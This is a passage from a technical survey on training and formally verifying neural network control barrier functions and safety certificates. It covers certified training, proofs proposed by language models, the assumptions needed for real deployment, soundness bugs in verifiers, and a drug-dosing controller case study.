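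F(x) = x + 1.5

F(x) = 10·ReLU(x) − 10·ReLU(−x) − 9x + 1.5.

The two formulas give the same output at every state, and the true minimum is 0.5. Bound propagation finds this minimum exactly for the first formula. For the second, its best lower bound is −3.5, because it relaxes the two neurons separately and their large weights magnify the error. One split at x = 0 would be enough here, but a trained network has many neurons with kinks in different places.

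### Learning from counterexamples

The usual way to combine training with verification is a loop called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis:

```
samples = states drawn from the region
repeat:
    train h (and the controller, if it is not fixed) on samples
    check the requirements over the whole region
    if the verifier proves them all: return h
    add the counterexamples to samples
```

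Any function the loop returns is valid, because the verifier has checked it, but the loop is not guaranteed to return one. The values of h at all states depend on the same weights, so a change that repairs h at one state can break it at another. Wang and colleagues describe a deadlock in which this keeps happening. Early in training, the gradient of h is also a poor guide to which control input is best, so they trained a second network to choose the input.

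The result can depend heavily on the starting weights. Kranzlmüller and colleagues ran FOSSIL, a tool built on this loop, from ten random starts per benchmark. On a linear system with six state variables, it succeeded from seven of the ten. The number of rounds averaged 11, with a standard deviation of 10. Li and colleagues note that the loop typically needs a specially designed initialization and that the final network may still be hard to verify.

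### Branch and bound inside the loop

Wang and colleagues (2023) were early to use branch and bound as the checking step for control barrier functions. Their loss also aims for a large certified set. Let ρ(x) be the distance from x to the edge of S, and let B(x) be the largest value of the derivative expression over the admissible inputs. Inside S, training aims for

min(ρ(x) − h(x), B(x)) = 0.

This equation requires both quantities to be non-negative and at least one to be zero. In effect, it makes h as large as the requirements allow, which pushes C toward the largest set the motor can keep safe. To leave a margin, the loss subtracts 0.05 from B, and a separate term pushes h below −0.05 outside S.

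The verifier ran every 20 epochs and added the centres of the boxes it left undecided to the training data. For the pendulum, the function passed after 240 epochs and a total of 1,214 seconds. With an SMT solver in place of branch and bound, the same training had not succeeded after 100 rounds and 5,312 seconds. One check took about 15 seconds with either method, but the solver returned only a few counterexamples at a time. It took 1.34 seconds per counterexample, while branch and bound took 0.004, counting undecided boxes as counterexamples.

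Wang and colleagues also trained a network with two layers of 256 neurons for a navigation task with four state variables, but they report verification figures only for the pendulum.

This loop still trains on individual states. If a box is undecided only because its bound is loose, its centre may already satisfy the condition, and training on that state does nothing to tighten the bound.

### Training on certified bounds

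Certified training includes the bound in the loss. This is possible because bound propagation consists of additions, multiplications and choices between two values, so training software can compute how the bound changes with each weight.

In the second formula for F, for example, replacing 10 with an adjustable weight k and 9 with k − 1 leaves the function equal to x + 1.5 for every k, so a loss based on samples does not depend on k. But for k ≥ 2 the certified lower bound is 1.5 − k/2, which rises as k falls. Training on the bound therefore reduces k from 10 to just below 3, where the bound becomes positive and the proof succeeds without a cut.

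For the barrier query, let g(x) be the larger of F(x) and −h(x), which must be positive at every state. If the training data is a collection of boxes that cover the region, the loss is

L = average over boxes of [max(0, ε − g_low) + λ·max(0, ε − g(x*))] + size term.

Here g_low is the certified lower bound on g over the box, x* is the worst state that a gradient search finds in the box, and ε is a small margin. The search term removes ordinary counterexamples quickly, and the bound term then makes the network easier to verify. Without the size term, training could satisfy the query by making h negative everywhere, which leaves C empty.

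Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, developed a loss of this form for stability rather than safety. They trained the controller together with its certificate, a Lyapunov function for a discrete-time system. They expect the method to extend to other safety properties but have not tested it on barrier functions.

The method also splits boxes during training. It starts with about as many boxes as fit in one training batch. After each epoch it halves every box it cannot yet verify, along whichever variable gives the two halves the lowest total loss. For a planar quadrotor with six state variables, the number of boxes grew from 46,336 to 29 million in an hour and a half of training. By then, 95.6% of the boxes could be verified without further splitting, and the verifier of Li and colleagues settled the rest. The verifier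 can start from the final training boxes instead of splitting the region from scratch.

The table compares the method with an earlier one that trains on counterexamples. It gives the size of each certified region as a share of the box used in certified training.

| System | States | Counterexamples: time | Region | Certified training: time | Time from training boxes | Region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
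| Pendulum, weak motor | 2 | 25 s | 33% | 12 s | 2.2 s | 79% |
| Path tracking, tight steering limit | 2 | 34 s | 29% | 17 s | 3.6 s | 39% |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 1.1 h | 0.06% | 144 s | 49 s | 1.0% |
| Planar quadrotor, partial measurements | 8 | 8.9 h | 0.0007% | over 12 h | 0.8 h | 0.11% |

For the six-state quadrotor, verification was 80 times faster with the training boxes and about 27 times faster without them. The tutorial by Li and colleagues reports a model that was only five times faster to verify on the planar quadrotor, but does not specify which version of the task this refers to. In the last row, the verifier did not finish within 12 hours without the training boxes, so much of the gain there came from reusing the splits. The new method was also at a disadvantage in that comparison because it had to verify a region 164 times as large.

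Volume ratios exaggerate differences in high dimensions. In eight dimensions, a region with 164 times the volume is only about 1.9 times as wide in each direction. The certified quadrotor regions also still fill only a small part of their boxes.

Training often took longer than training with counterexamples, although Shi and colleagues report the lowest total time on the eight-state quadrotor. They acknowledge that verification can still fail after training and that all their systems have few state variables.

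### A loss of zero as the proof

Shi and colleagues leave the last few per cent of the boxes to a separate verifier. Kranzlmüller and colleagues instead train until the certified loss is exactly zero, at which point the loss itself is the proof. Their method, set-based training, applies to barrier certificates for continuous-time systems with fixed dynamics. In the sign convention used here, the loss is the sum of three terms:

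- for the unsafe states, max(0, ε + upper bound on h);
- for the initial states, max(0, −lower bound on h);
- for each piece Z of the boundary, max(0, ε − lower bound on dh/dt over Z).

None of the terms can be negative, so if the total is zero, each term is zero. Then h is negative at every unsafe state and non-negative at every initial state, and it rises at a rate of at least ε everywhere on the boundary of C. The second term also prevents C from becoming empty.

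The boundary moves whenever the weights change, so the method must find it again at every training step. It encloses the boundary in zonotopes. A zonotope is the set of points reached by starting at a centre and adding fixed vectors, each multiplied by a factor between −1 and 1. Boxes are zonotopes, but zonotopes can also be slanted. The method passes a zonotope of states through the network and obtains another zonotope that encloses the values of h. Both zonotopes share the same factors, so the method can identify states that cannot give h = 0 and remove them. It then splits the remaining region and repeats the process. Every removal uses a certified bound, so the method cannot miss part of the boundary, whereas checking only the corners of a grid can.

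On 13 benchmarks with two to nine state variables, set-based training succeeded from all ten random starts every time. FOSSIL did so on ten of the 13 benchmarks. The largest difference in time was on a linear system with eight state variables, where set-based training averaged 1.0 second and FOSSIL averaged 47.7. FOSSIL was faster on four benchmarks, although the paper describes it as consistently slower. On one of these, which has exponential dynamics, FOSSIL took 0.1 seconds and set-based training took 19.

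The networks were very small. The largest hidden layer in the main tests had ten neurons, and eight of the 13 benchmarks, including every one with more than three state variables, used a single linear layer. In those eight cases h is w·x + b, so its gradient is constant and the boundary of C is flat. The results show that the method can handle nine state variables when h is linear, but they don't show how it would perform with a large network.

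Kranzlmüller and colleagues also chose the network, the learning rate and the amount of splitting separately for each benchmark, and these choices affected the success rate. On a linear system with four state variables, the single linear layer always succeeded, while a network with two hidden layers of five neurons succeeded in 30% to 50% of runs. On the exponential benchmark, the single layer never succeeded. The two-layer network always failed with the coarsest enclosure of the boundary but succeeded in 90% of runs with one of the finer enclosures.

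The loss has no term that keeps the system inside the region under study. In the four benchmarks that share one set of equations, with three, five, seven and nine state variables, the first variable grows at a rate of about 1 and the region is only 0.6 wide. Every trajectory therefore leaves the region within about 0.6 units of time, and the proof does not cover what happens after that.

### Training with random disturbances

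Kong and colleagues apply the same principle to their certificates for systems with random noise. They add up the certified violations of the four conditions on V = 1 − h over all the cells of the state space. A total of zero proves that the certificate is valid. As a partial converse, they prove that if a network satisfies the conditions strictly, its loss approaches zero as the cells shrink. This does not guarantee that training will find such a network.

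To limit the number of cells, the method splits only those with the worst violations and periodically merges neighbouring cells that pass by a wide margin. On a pendulum with a fixed controller, it needed 9,227 cells, compared with 49,306 for an earlier method that verifies after training, but it took 423 seconds instead of 129. On a family of random-growth models, the earlier method ran out of memory at three state variables. The new method reached five, which took almost 32 hours and 342,208 cells.

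The same loss can train a controller and its certificate together, because the bound on the expected change of V depends on the weights of both networks. Kong and colleagues did this for four systems with a target probability of 95%. The hardest was a tilt-rotor aircraft with three state variables, which had to move from near-hover to forward flight. Training took almost 23 hours. All four systems reached their goals safely in every simulation run.

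### Certificates proposed by a language model

*LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses a large language model to write h as a short formula instead of training a neural network. For systems with a free input, the model also writes a formula for the controller.

The software turns each requirement into a separate statement to prove. After a quick test on samples, it sends most statements to SMT solvers and the others to Lean, a proof assistant in which a small trusted program checks every step of a proof. If the solvers can't decide a statement, a language model tries to prove it in Lean and uses the error messages to repair failed attempts. The software returns counterexamples and unfinished proofs to the first model, which proposes another formula, up to a total of five formulas.

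One example has two state variables, with the dynamics

dx₁/dt = x₂ + u₁,

dx₂/dt = −0.3x₁ − 0.2(1 + cos x₁)x₂ − 0.1x₁³ + u₂.

Each input must stay between −1 and 1. The model proposed h = 1 − x₁² − x₂² and the controller uᵢ = −xᵢ/(1 + xᵢ²). The solvers confirmed that the inputs stay within their limits and that h has the right sign at the initial and unsafe states, but they could not prove the condition on the boundary of C. There, x₁² + x₂² = 1 and

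dh/dt = 2x₁²/(1 + x₁²) + 2x₂²/(1 + x₂²) + (0.2x₁² − 1.4)x₁x₂ + 0.4(1 + cos x₁)x₂².

The first two terms add up to at least 1, because neither x₁² nor x₂² exceeds 1. The third term is at least −0.7, because x₁x₂ lies between −0.5 and 0.5. The last term is never negative, so dh/dt is at least 0.3. The model proved this bound in Lean on its third attempt.

LLM2Cert verified 81 of 105 benchmark systems, which covered stability as well as safety. For 63 of the 81, the first formula worked without feedback. Lean mattered most when the dynamics or the formulas were not polynomial. Given the same formulas, the solvers alone could verify all 41 of the successful polynomial cases but only 18 of the other 40.

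FOSSIL's newer version supports 49 of the systems. It verified eight of them under its own conditions, and five of those proofs held when Cao, Song and colleagues removed all tolerances and exclusions. LLM2Cert verified 38 of the 49. The method of Vertovec and colleagues suited eight systems, of which it verified four and LLM2Cert verified seven.

Most of the systems come from published papers, so the language model may have seen some of their certificates in training. It verified 66 of the 80 systems from the literature but only 8 of the 14 newly constructed ones. The new systems also have more state variables and stronger coupling, so the gap does not show whether the model relied on certificates it had already seen.

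The method also replaces a learned controller with a formula instead of certifying it. An engineer who already has a trained network could use the method most directly by checking that the formula for h is a valid control barrier function and then putting it into a safety filter.

### Does training for verification shrink the certified set?

A network trained to be easy to verify may plausibly certify less of S or control the system less well. The loss includes a margin, which gives some reason to expect this. In the earlier one-variable example, pulling the edge of C back from 1.5 to 1.4 raised the margin from zero to 0.095. That shortens C by 7%, but the same reduction in every direction would remove about a third of the volume in six dimensions. Wang and colleagues note that the margin in their loss makes the certified set smaller. Their pendulum set was somewhat smaller than the one from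 a fine grid computation, but larger than the one from the method without verification.

The results of Shi and colleagues suggest the opposite, since their certified regions were larger than those from counterexample training on every system where they compared the two. With looser bounds, an engineer has to settle for a smaller region that the verifier can finish checking, so tighter bounds can enlarge the region by more than the margin shrinks it. In three of four cases, coverage was also higher with *SEEV*'s penalty on the number of linear pieces. But Shi and colleagues compared only certified regions, so their study does not measure whether a controller trained without regard for verification might work from a larger region that nobody can certify.

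Wang and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that a barrier function can reduce performance. They used theirs as a safety filter while a robot learned to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. The robot collided in several runs without the filter and in none with it. The filtered robot earned more reward at first, but it then improved more slowly and finished with less. They attribute the weaker result to a certified set smaller than the largest possible one, which kept the robot out of some safe states. A barrier function that certified a larger set would therefore recover some of the lost reward.

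That experiment measures the effect of the filter. To measure the effect of training a controller to be verifiable, someone would have to train the same controller with and without the certified loss and compare quantities such as tracking error or energy use. Shi and colleagues report only verification times and region sizes, and Kong and colleagues don't make this comparison for their jointly trained controllers.

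## What a verified barrier function proves about a real system

A "verified" answer is a theorem about equations. Applying it to a machine requires further premises, most of which no verifier can check. The full argument runs:

1. The machine moves as the equations in the query predict.
2. The controller receives the machine's true state.
3. The machine starts in C.
4. The controller updates its output as often and as promptly as the proof assumes.
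5. The safe set S excludes every state the user wants to avoid, now and later.
6. The verifier's answer is true, and it is true of the program that actually runs.

Therefore the machine never enters a state the user wants to avoid.

The hand-made pendulum certificate is a good test case because its margin is easy to calculate. With α = 1, the derivative expression F equals exactly 0.25 at every state.

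### A heavier load

Suppose a load makes the torque from gravity 2.1 times as large as in the model. The controller still cancels only the original torque. At a small angle θ, a pendulum at rest has a net torque of 1.1 sin θ − θ, which points outward. The pendulum leans further and falls over, even though the verified result was correct for the lighter pendulum.

The best reply is to put the uncertainty into the query. If an unknown torque d also acts on the pendulum, the expression becomes

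F(x, d) = 0.25 − (θ + 2ω)d.

In C, θ + 2ω lies between −1 and 1, so the condition holds for every d smaller than 0.25, a quarter of the motor's maximum torque. The disturbance may change over time, so this result covers gusts and friction as well as errors in the model.

How much model error a proof covers depends on how the query describes the error. A load that makes gravity 1 + δ times as strong adds a torque of δ sin θ. If the query treats this torque as an arbitrary disturbance, the proof covers loads up to δ = 0.45. If the query instead includes δ as an extra variable, it preserves the link between the added torque and the angle, and the proof covers loads up to δ = 0.86.

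A disturbance that enters linearly needs no extra dimension, since its worst value is at one end of its range. Other uncertain quantities need one dimension each. Both kinds of uncertainty shrink the margin. Allowing disturbances up to 0.2 reduces the pendulum's margin to 0.05, a fifth of the original. By the earlier grid estimate, the same reduction in a system with six state variables would require 125 times as many pieces, even with bounds whose error shrinks quadratically. The range of d must come from experiments on the machine.

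### Errors in the measured state

If the pendulum's angle sensor slips and reads 15 degrees too low, the controller pushes too weakly. The pendulum settles at a lean of about 29 degrees, just outside C.

With a measurement error e, the controller computes π(x + e) instead of π(x). For the pendulum, an angle error e₁ and a velocity error e₂ change the torque by at most 2|e₁| + |e₂|, so the proof still holds if this sum is below 0.25. That allows an angle error of up to 7 degrees if the velocity measurement is exact.

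With a neural controller, the verifier can include the error e in the query, which doubles the number of dimensions if every state variable has its own error. The added dimensions are usually narrow, so each may need to be split only a few times. Alternatively, one can bound how much e can change the controller's output and treat that change as a disturbance. This adds no dimensions but gives a looser result.

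Neither approach is enough for a controller that relies on a camera. A verification query would need a guaranteed bound on the vision system's error, and there is usually no equation that gives the image for each state of the world.

### Starting outside C

Someone might switch the controller on while the pendulum is at 29 degrees and swinging outward at a speed of 0.9, too fast for the motor to stop it within 60 degrees.

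The remedy is to evaluate h first and hand over control only if h is not negative. This requires no extra verification. The check needs a small allowance for measurement error. If both measurements are accurate to 0.02, a measured h of at least 0.04 guarantees that the pendulum is in C. The check has to be repeated after any event the model leaves out, such as a collision or a power cut.

### Updates and delays

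The continuous-time proof assumes that the torque follows the state at every instant. A computer instead reads the sensors every τ units of time and holds the torque constant in between. For small angles, each update multiplies the area of a patch of states by

(e^τ + 3e^(−τ))/2 − 1.

This factor exceeds 1 when τ is greater than ln 3, or about 1.1, so some swings grow instead of dying out. For a small weight on a one-metre rod, this threshold corresponds to an update every 0.35 seconds.

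Much faster updates restore the proof. While the pendulum is in C, its angle changes at a rate of at most 0.58 and its velocity at a rate of at most 0.83, even with an error of 0.25 in the torque. The held torque is therefore wrong by at most 1.98τ, which stays below 0.25 if τ is at most 0.126. For τ between 0.126 and 1.1, this argument is inconclusive. A delay between measurement and action has the same effect as a longer interval, because the error in the torque depends on the age of the measurement.

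All these errors use up the same margin of 0.25. If the pendulum must tolerate a disturbance of 0.1 and an angle error of 1.5 degrees, about 0.098 remains for timing. The one-metre pendulum then needs about 64 updates a second, assuming no delay. An engineer who checks each error separately against the full margin could approve a combination that the proof does not cover.

Another option is to verify the discrete-time condition for the controller's actual time step, which leaves a smaller margin. That proof covers the state only at each step, so the motion between steps needs a separate bound.

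### When a new obstacle appears

A certificate does not cover hazards that the user left out of the unsafe set. If someone puts up a shelf 25 degrees from the vertical, the pendulum can hit it without leaving C.

The invariance proof still holds, so the first step is to repeat only the containment query, this time on the obstacle. If h is negative there, the old certificate still works. Otherwise, the controller or the barrier function has to change.

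Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, change them only near the obstacle. Their method applies to discrete-time systems. It draws a box around the obstacle, by default leaving a gap of twice the obstacle's width on each side, and keeps the old controller and barrier function outside the box. Inside, it looks for a new barrier function in up to three stages:

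- It keeps every layer of an existing barrier network except the last. The new function is linear in the last layer's weights, so linear programming can find them.
- If no such weights exist, it adjusts the controller as well.
- If that fails too, it retrains the controller and the barrier function inside the box.

The linear program imposes the conditions at grid points, with an extra margin based on how fast the functions can change between those points. This covers every state in the box without a neural network verifier. A final check compares the two barrier functions wherever the system can cross into or out of the box, to ensure their values do not fall too far at the crossing.

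The experiments used two small control problems called B1 and B2, a car that must climb a hill, and a pendulum. They added five new obstacles to each, one after another. The table gives times in seconds.

| Benchmark | Original certificate | Full retraining, first obstacle | Repair, first obstacle | Repair, later obstacles (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 617 | 1,516 | 68 | 14 |
| B2 | 685 | 1,310 | 50 | 22 |
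| Mountain car | 796 | 1,114 | 322 | 29 |
| Pendulum | 1,260 | failed | 932 | 85 |

Repair succeeded in all 20 cases, and changing the last layer was enough in 15 of them. Full retraining succeeded in only three cases within its two-hour limit. The paper's headline speedup of 17.3 times is the average over those three cases, where the individual speedups were about 22, 26 and 3.5 times. The median repair took 29 seconds. After five obstacles, the repaired controllers earned 16.2% less reward on average than the originals.

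The size of the box affects repair. When Lv and colleagues reduced the gap around the obstacle to 60% of its default, repair failed on all four benchmarks. Larger boxes took longer, and some needed local retraining.

Until the repair is finished, the system has no valid certificate for the new surroundings. A mining robot can stop and wait 29 seconds, or even the 15 minutes that the slowest repair took, but an aircraft needs a safe fallback until then.

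The proof also depends on knowing every state at which the system might enter the box. Lv and colleagues find these states by reachability analysis, which normally covers a limited time, and they do not explain how they extend it to unlimited time. A more cautious check would treat every state in C that leads into the box in one step as a possible entry. Their method does not account for perception errors or model mismatch, but they suggest enlarging the obstacle or the margins when limits on these errors are available.

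### Can the verifier be wrong?

Bound propagation is sound in theory, but a verifier is a large program that can contain bugs. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) tested verifiers on 26 small classification networks, trained on synthetic data, with 206 planted counterexamples. They trained the networks so that the usual gradient searches would miss these counterexamples, so the verifiers had to rely on their bounds.

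Three well-known verifiers gave false "verified" answers. On a network with nine planted counterexamples, alpha-beta-CROWN, the verifier of Li and colleagues, wrongly verified all nine cases when it split neurons and six when it split inputs. The developers have since fixed the cause, a wrong assumption about averaging layers in its bounding library, auto_LiRPA. Barrier functions rarely contain such layers, but an error in the rule for any one operation can invalidate a proof. The cause of the false answers from another verifier, Marabou, remains unknown.

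Comparing tools also exposes errors. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports results for seven tools. On the main benchmarks, three of them gave incorrect answers or failed to supply a valid counterexample. This happened 62 times, 55 of them with one tool. The organisers found that, because of rounding, the same counterexample could violate a property on one computer and satisfy it on another. When they allowed a tolerance of one millionth, the total rose to 495 across five tools. Alpha-beta-CROWN had none under either rule. However, the organisers usually don't know the right answer, so a false "verified" goes unnoticed unless another tool finds a counterexample.

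Rounding also makes the deployed network differ from the one in the proof. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different result. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks whose classifications depend on these differences. One classified 98% of test images correctly in some computing environments and 0.1% in others. None of the ten verifier configurations they tested was reliable for the deployed networks, even though the underlying methods are sound for exact arithmetic.

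These networks were designed to deceive, and an ordinary controller is much less sensitive to rounding. Adding n numbers in any order gives an error of at most roughly n·r times the sum of their absolute values, where r is about 6 × 10⁻⁸ in 32-bit arithmetic. For 64 terms whose absolute values sum to 10, that is about 0.00004. An engineer can propagate these bounds through the controller's layers and treat the result as another disturbance. With a fixed controller, only π runs on the machine, so rounding in h matters only during verification. A safety filter also evaluates h, so rounding in h then needs the same treatment. Szász and colleagues say that bound propagation can be sound for a deployed network if it follows the machine's exact precision and order of operations.

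### Proofs that another program can check

Proving that a whole verifier is correct would be nearly infeasible, according to *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025). It is more practical for the verifier to output a proof that a much smaller program can check. For branch and bound, the proof could list the final boxes and the bounds that settle each one. The checker would confirm that the boxes cover the region and that every bound is valid.

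The checker has to be more trustworthy than the verifier. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that Marabou's built-in checker itself uses floating-point arithmetic. Researchers have also built a separate checker in Imandra, a language that supports formal proof. Checking with exact fractions avoids rounding. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that checking a pruning step this way takes time proportional to the size of its certificate. That result is for piecewise linear constraints, but a barrier condition may also contain products, sines and tanh.

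The main drawback of recording a proof is the size of the record. In the planar quadrotor proof described earlier, the verifier processed 1.1 billion subproblems with clipping. A record of them would fill 110 gigabytes, even at only 100 bytes each. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) describes ways to remove unnecessary steps from the proofs of an existing verifier. The best method made the proofs 37% to 82% smaller and 30% to 88% faster to check, but added 7% to 20% to the verification time.

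The fast verifiers used for barrier functions are harder to cover with formal proofs. *TorchLean* (2026) proves interval bounds sound in the proof assistant Lean and implements a basic form of linear bound propagation there. The full method, with optimized bounds and branch and bound, is still in development. For now, an engineer can make a false answer less likely, though not impossible, by running a second, independent verifier and requiring a margin well above the rounding error.

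### A drug-dosing controller with two proofs

*Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) combines a neural network verifier with a proof assistant. Its controller, a network with hidden layers of 128 and 64 ReLU neurons, chooses a dose of vancomycin every 12 hours based on the patient's drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. Vancomycin is an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys if its concentration in the blood gets too high.

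In the model, the concentration after a dose rises to a peak and then falls. The body absorbs the drug at a rate kₐ and eliminates it at a rate kₑ, and V is the volume through which it spreads. A dose D then adds at most pD to the concentration, where

p = (kₐ/kₑ)^(−kₑ/(kₐ − kₑ)) / V.

Marabou checks a property of the network alone. For every concentration c up to the safe limit, and every permitted value of the other inputs, the chosen dose must satisfy

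c + p·dose ≤ safe limit.

A proof by induction in the proof assistant Rocq extends this to any number of doses. The time between doses must be at least the time a dose takes to peak, so the contributions of all earlier doses are already falling when the controller gives a new one. The new dose adds at most p·dose to the current concentration c, so the total stays within the limit until the next decision, when the same argument applies. In effect, the safe limit minus c is a barrier function, checked at the dosing times.

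With this division of work, the verifier does not have to handle the dynamics, which contain exponentials. The proof also accounts for the dosing interval, so the controller does not have to act continuously. But the approach works only because the researchers found a simple property of the network that implies safety for the whole system.

The proof still assumes that the patient's kₐ, kₑ and V are known. If kₐ is 1 per hour and kidney damage halves kₑ from 0.1 to 0.05 per hour, a dose calculated to peak exactly at the safe limit would push the concentration 10% above it. Using the lowest plausible kₑ in the query would prevent this without adding a dimension, but patients would receive smaller doses. The model also describes a drug absorbed from the gut, but doctors normally give vancomycin for severe infections through a vein because the gut absorbs very little of it.

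The safety property only limits overdosing. A controller that always gave almost no drug would satisfy it but leave the infection untreated. Sirman and colleagues trained the network on simulated patients and did not evaluate how well it doses.

The formal argument also has gaps. Rocq accepts Marabou's answer as an axiom, without a proof it can check, so an error in Marabou or in the translation could invalidate the result. Marabou's handling of strict inequalities also forced a change to the property. Within 1% of the safe limit, the network only has to choose a dose below a small threshold, which the proof treats as zero. A real device would have to round such doses down to zero.

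The theorem as printed also leaves out any drug in the blood before treatment begins. The first dose depends on this initial concentration, but the total concentration in the theorem includes only the doses the controller gives. Adding the initial concentration as a term that decays over time would fix this, and the same induction would work.

### How far from machines in use?

Apart from systems with a special structure, such as monotone ones, the largest complete proof described so far for a nonlinear neural barrier function covers eight state variables. The nine control tasks with neural safety certificates in the competition that Kaulen and colleagues describe have two to six state variables. A quadrotor has twelve, not counting any needed to model its motors, its battery or the wind.

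Most of the experiments also simplify sensing by giving the controller the exact state. The eight-state quadrotor from the work on certified training is more realistic, since it had only partial measurements, but its certified region was tiny.

Lv and colleagues tested their controllers in simulation, as did the researchers who verified spacecraft docking. The F-16 flights show that a related safety filter can work on a real aircraft, but that filter did not use a verified neural barrier function. Regulators have taken some interest in the underlying methods. In 2023, EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, published a report with Collins Aerospace, cited by Kaulen and colleagues, on using formal methods to assure machine learning. The report is not an approval of any particular controller, and an engineer seeking approval would still have to supply evidence about the machine's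 dynamics, sensors and timing.
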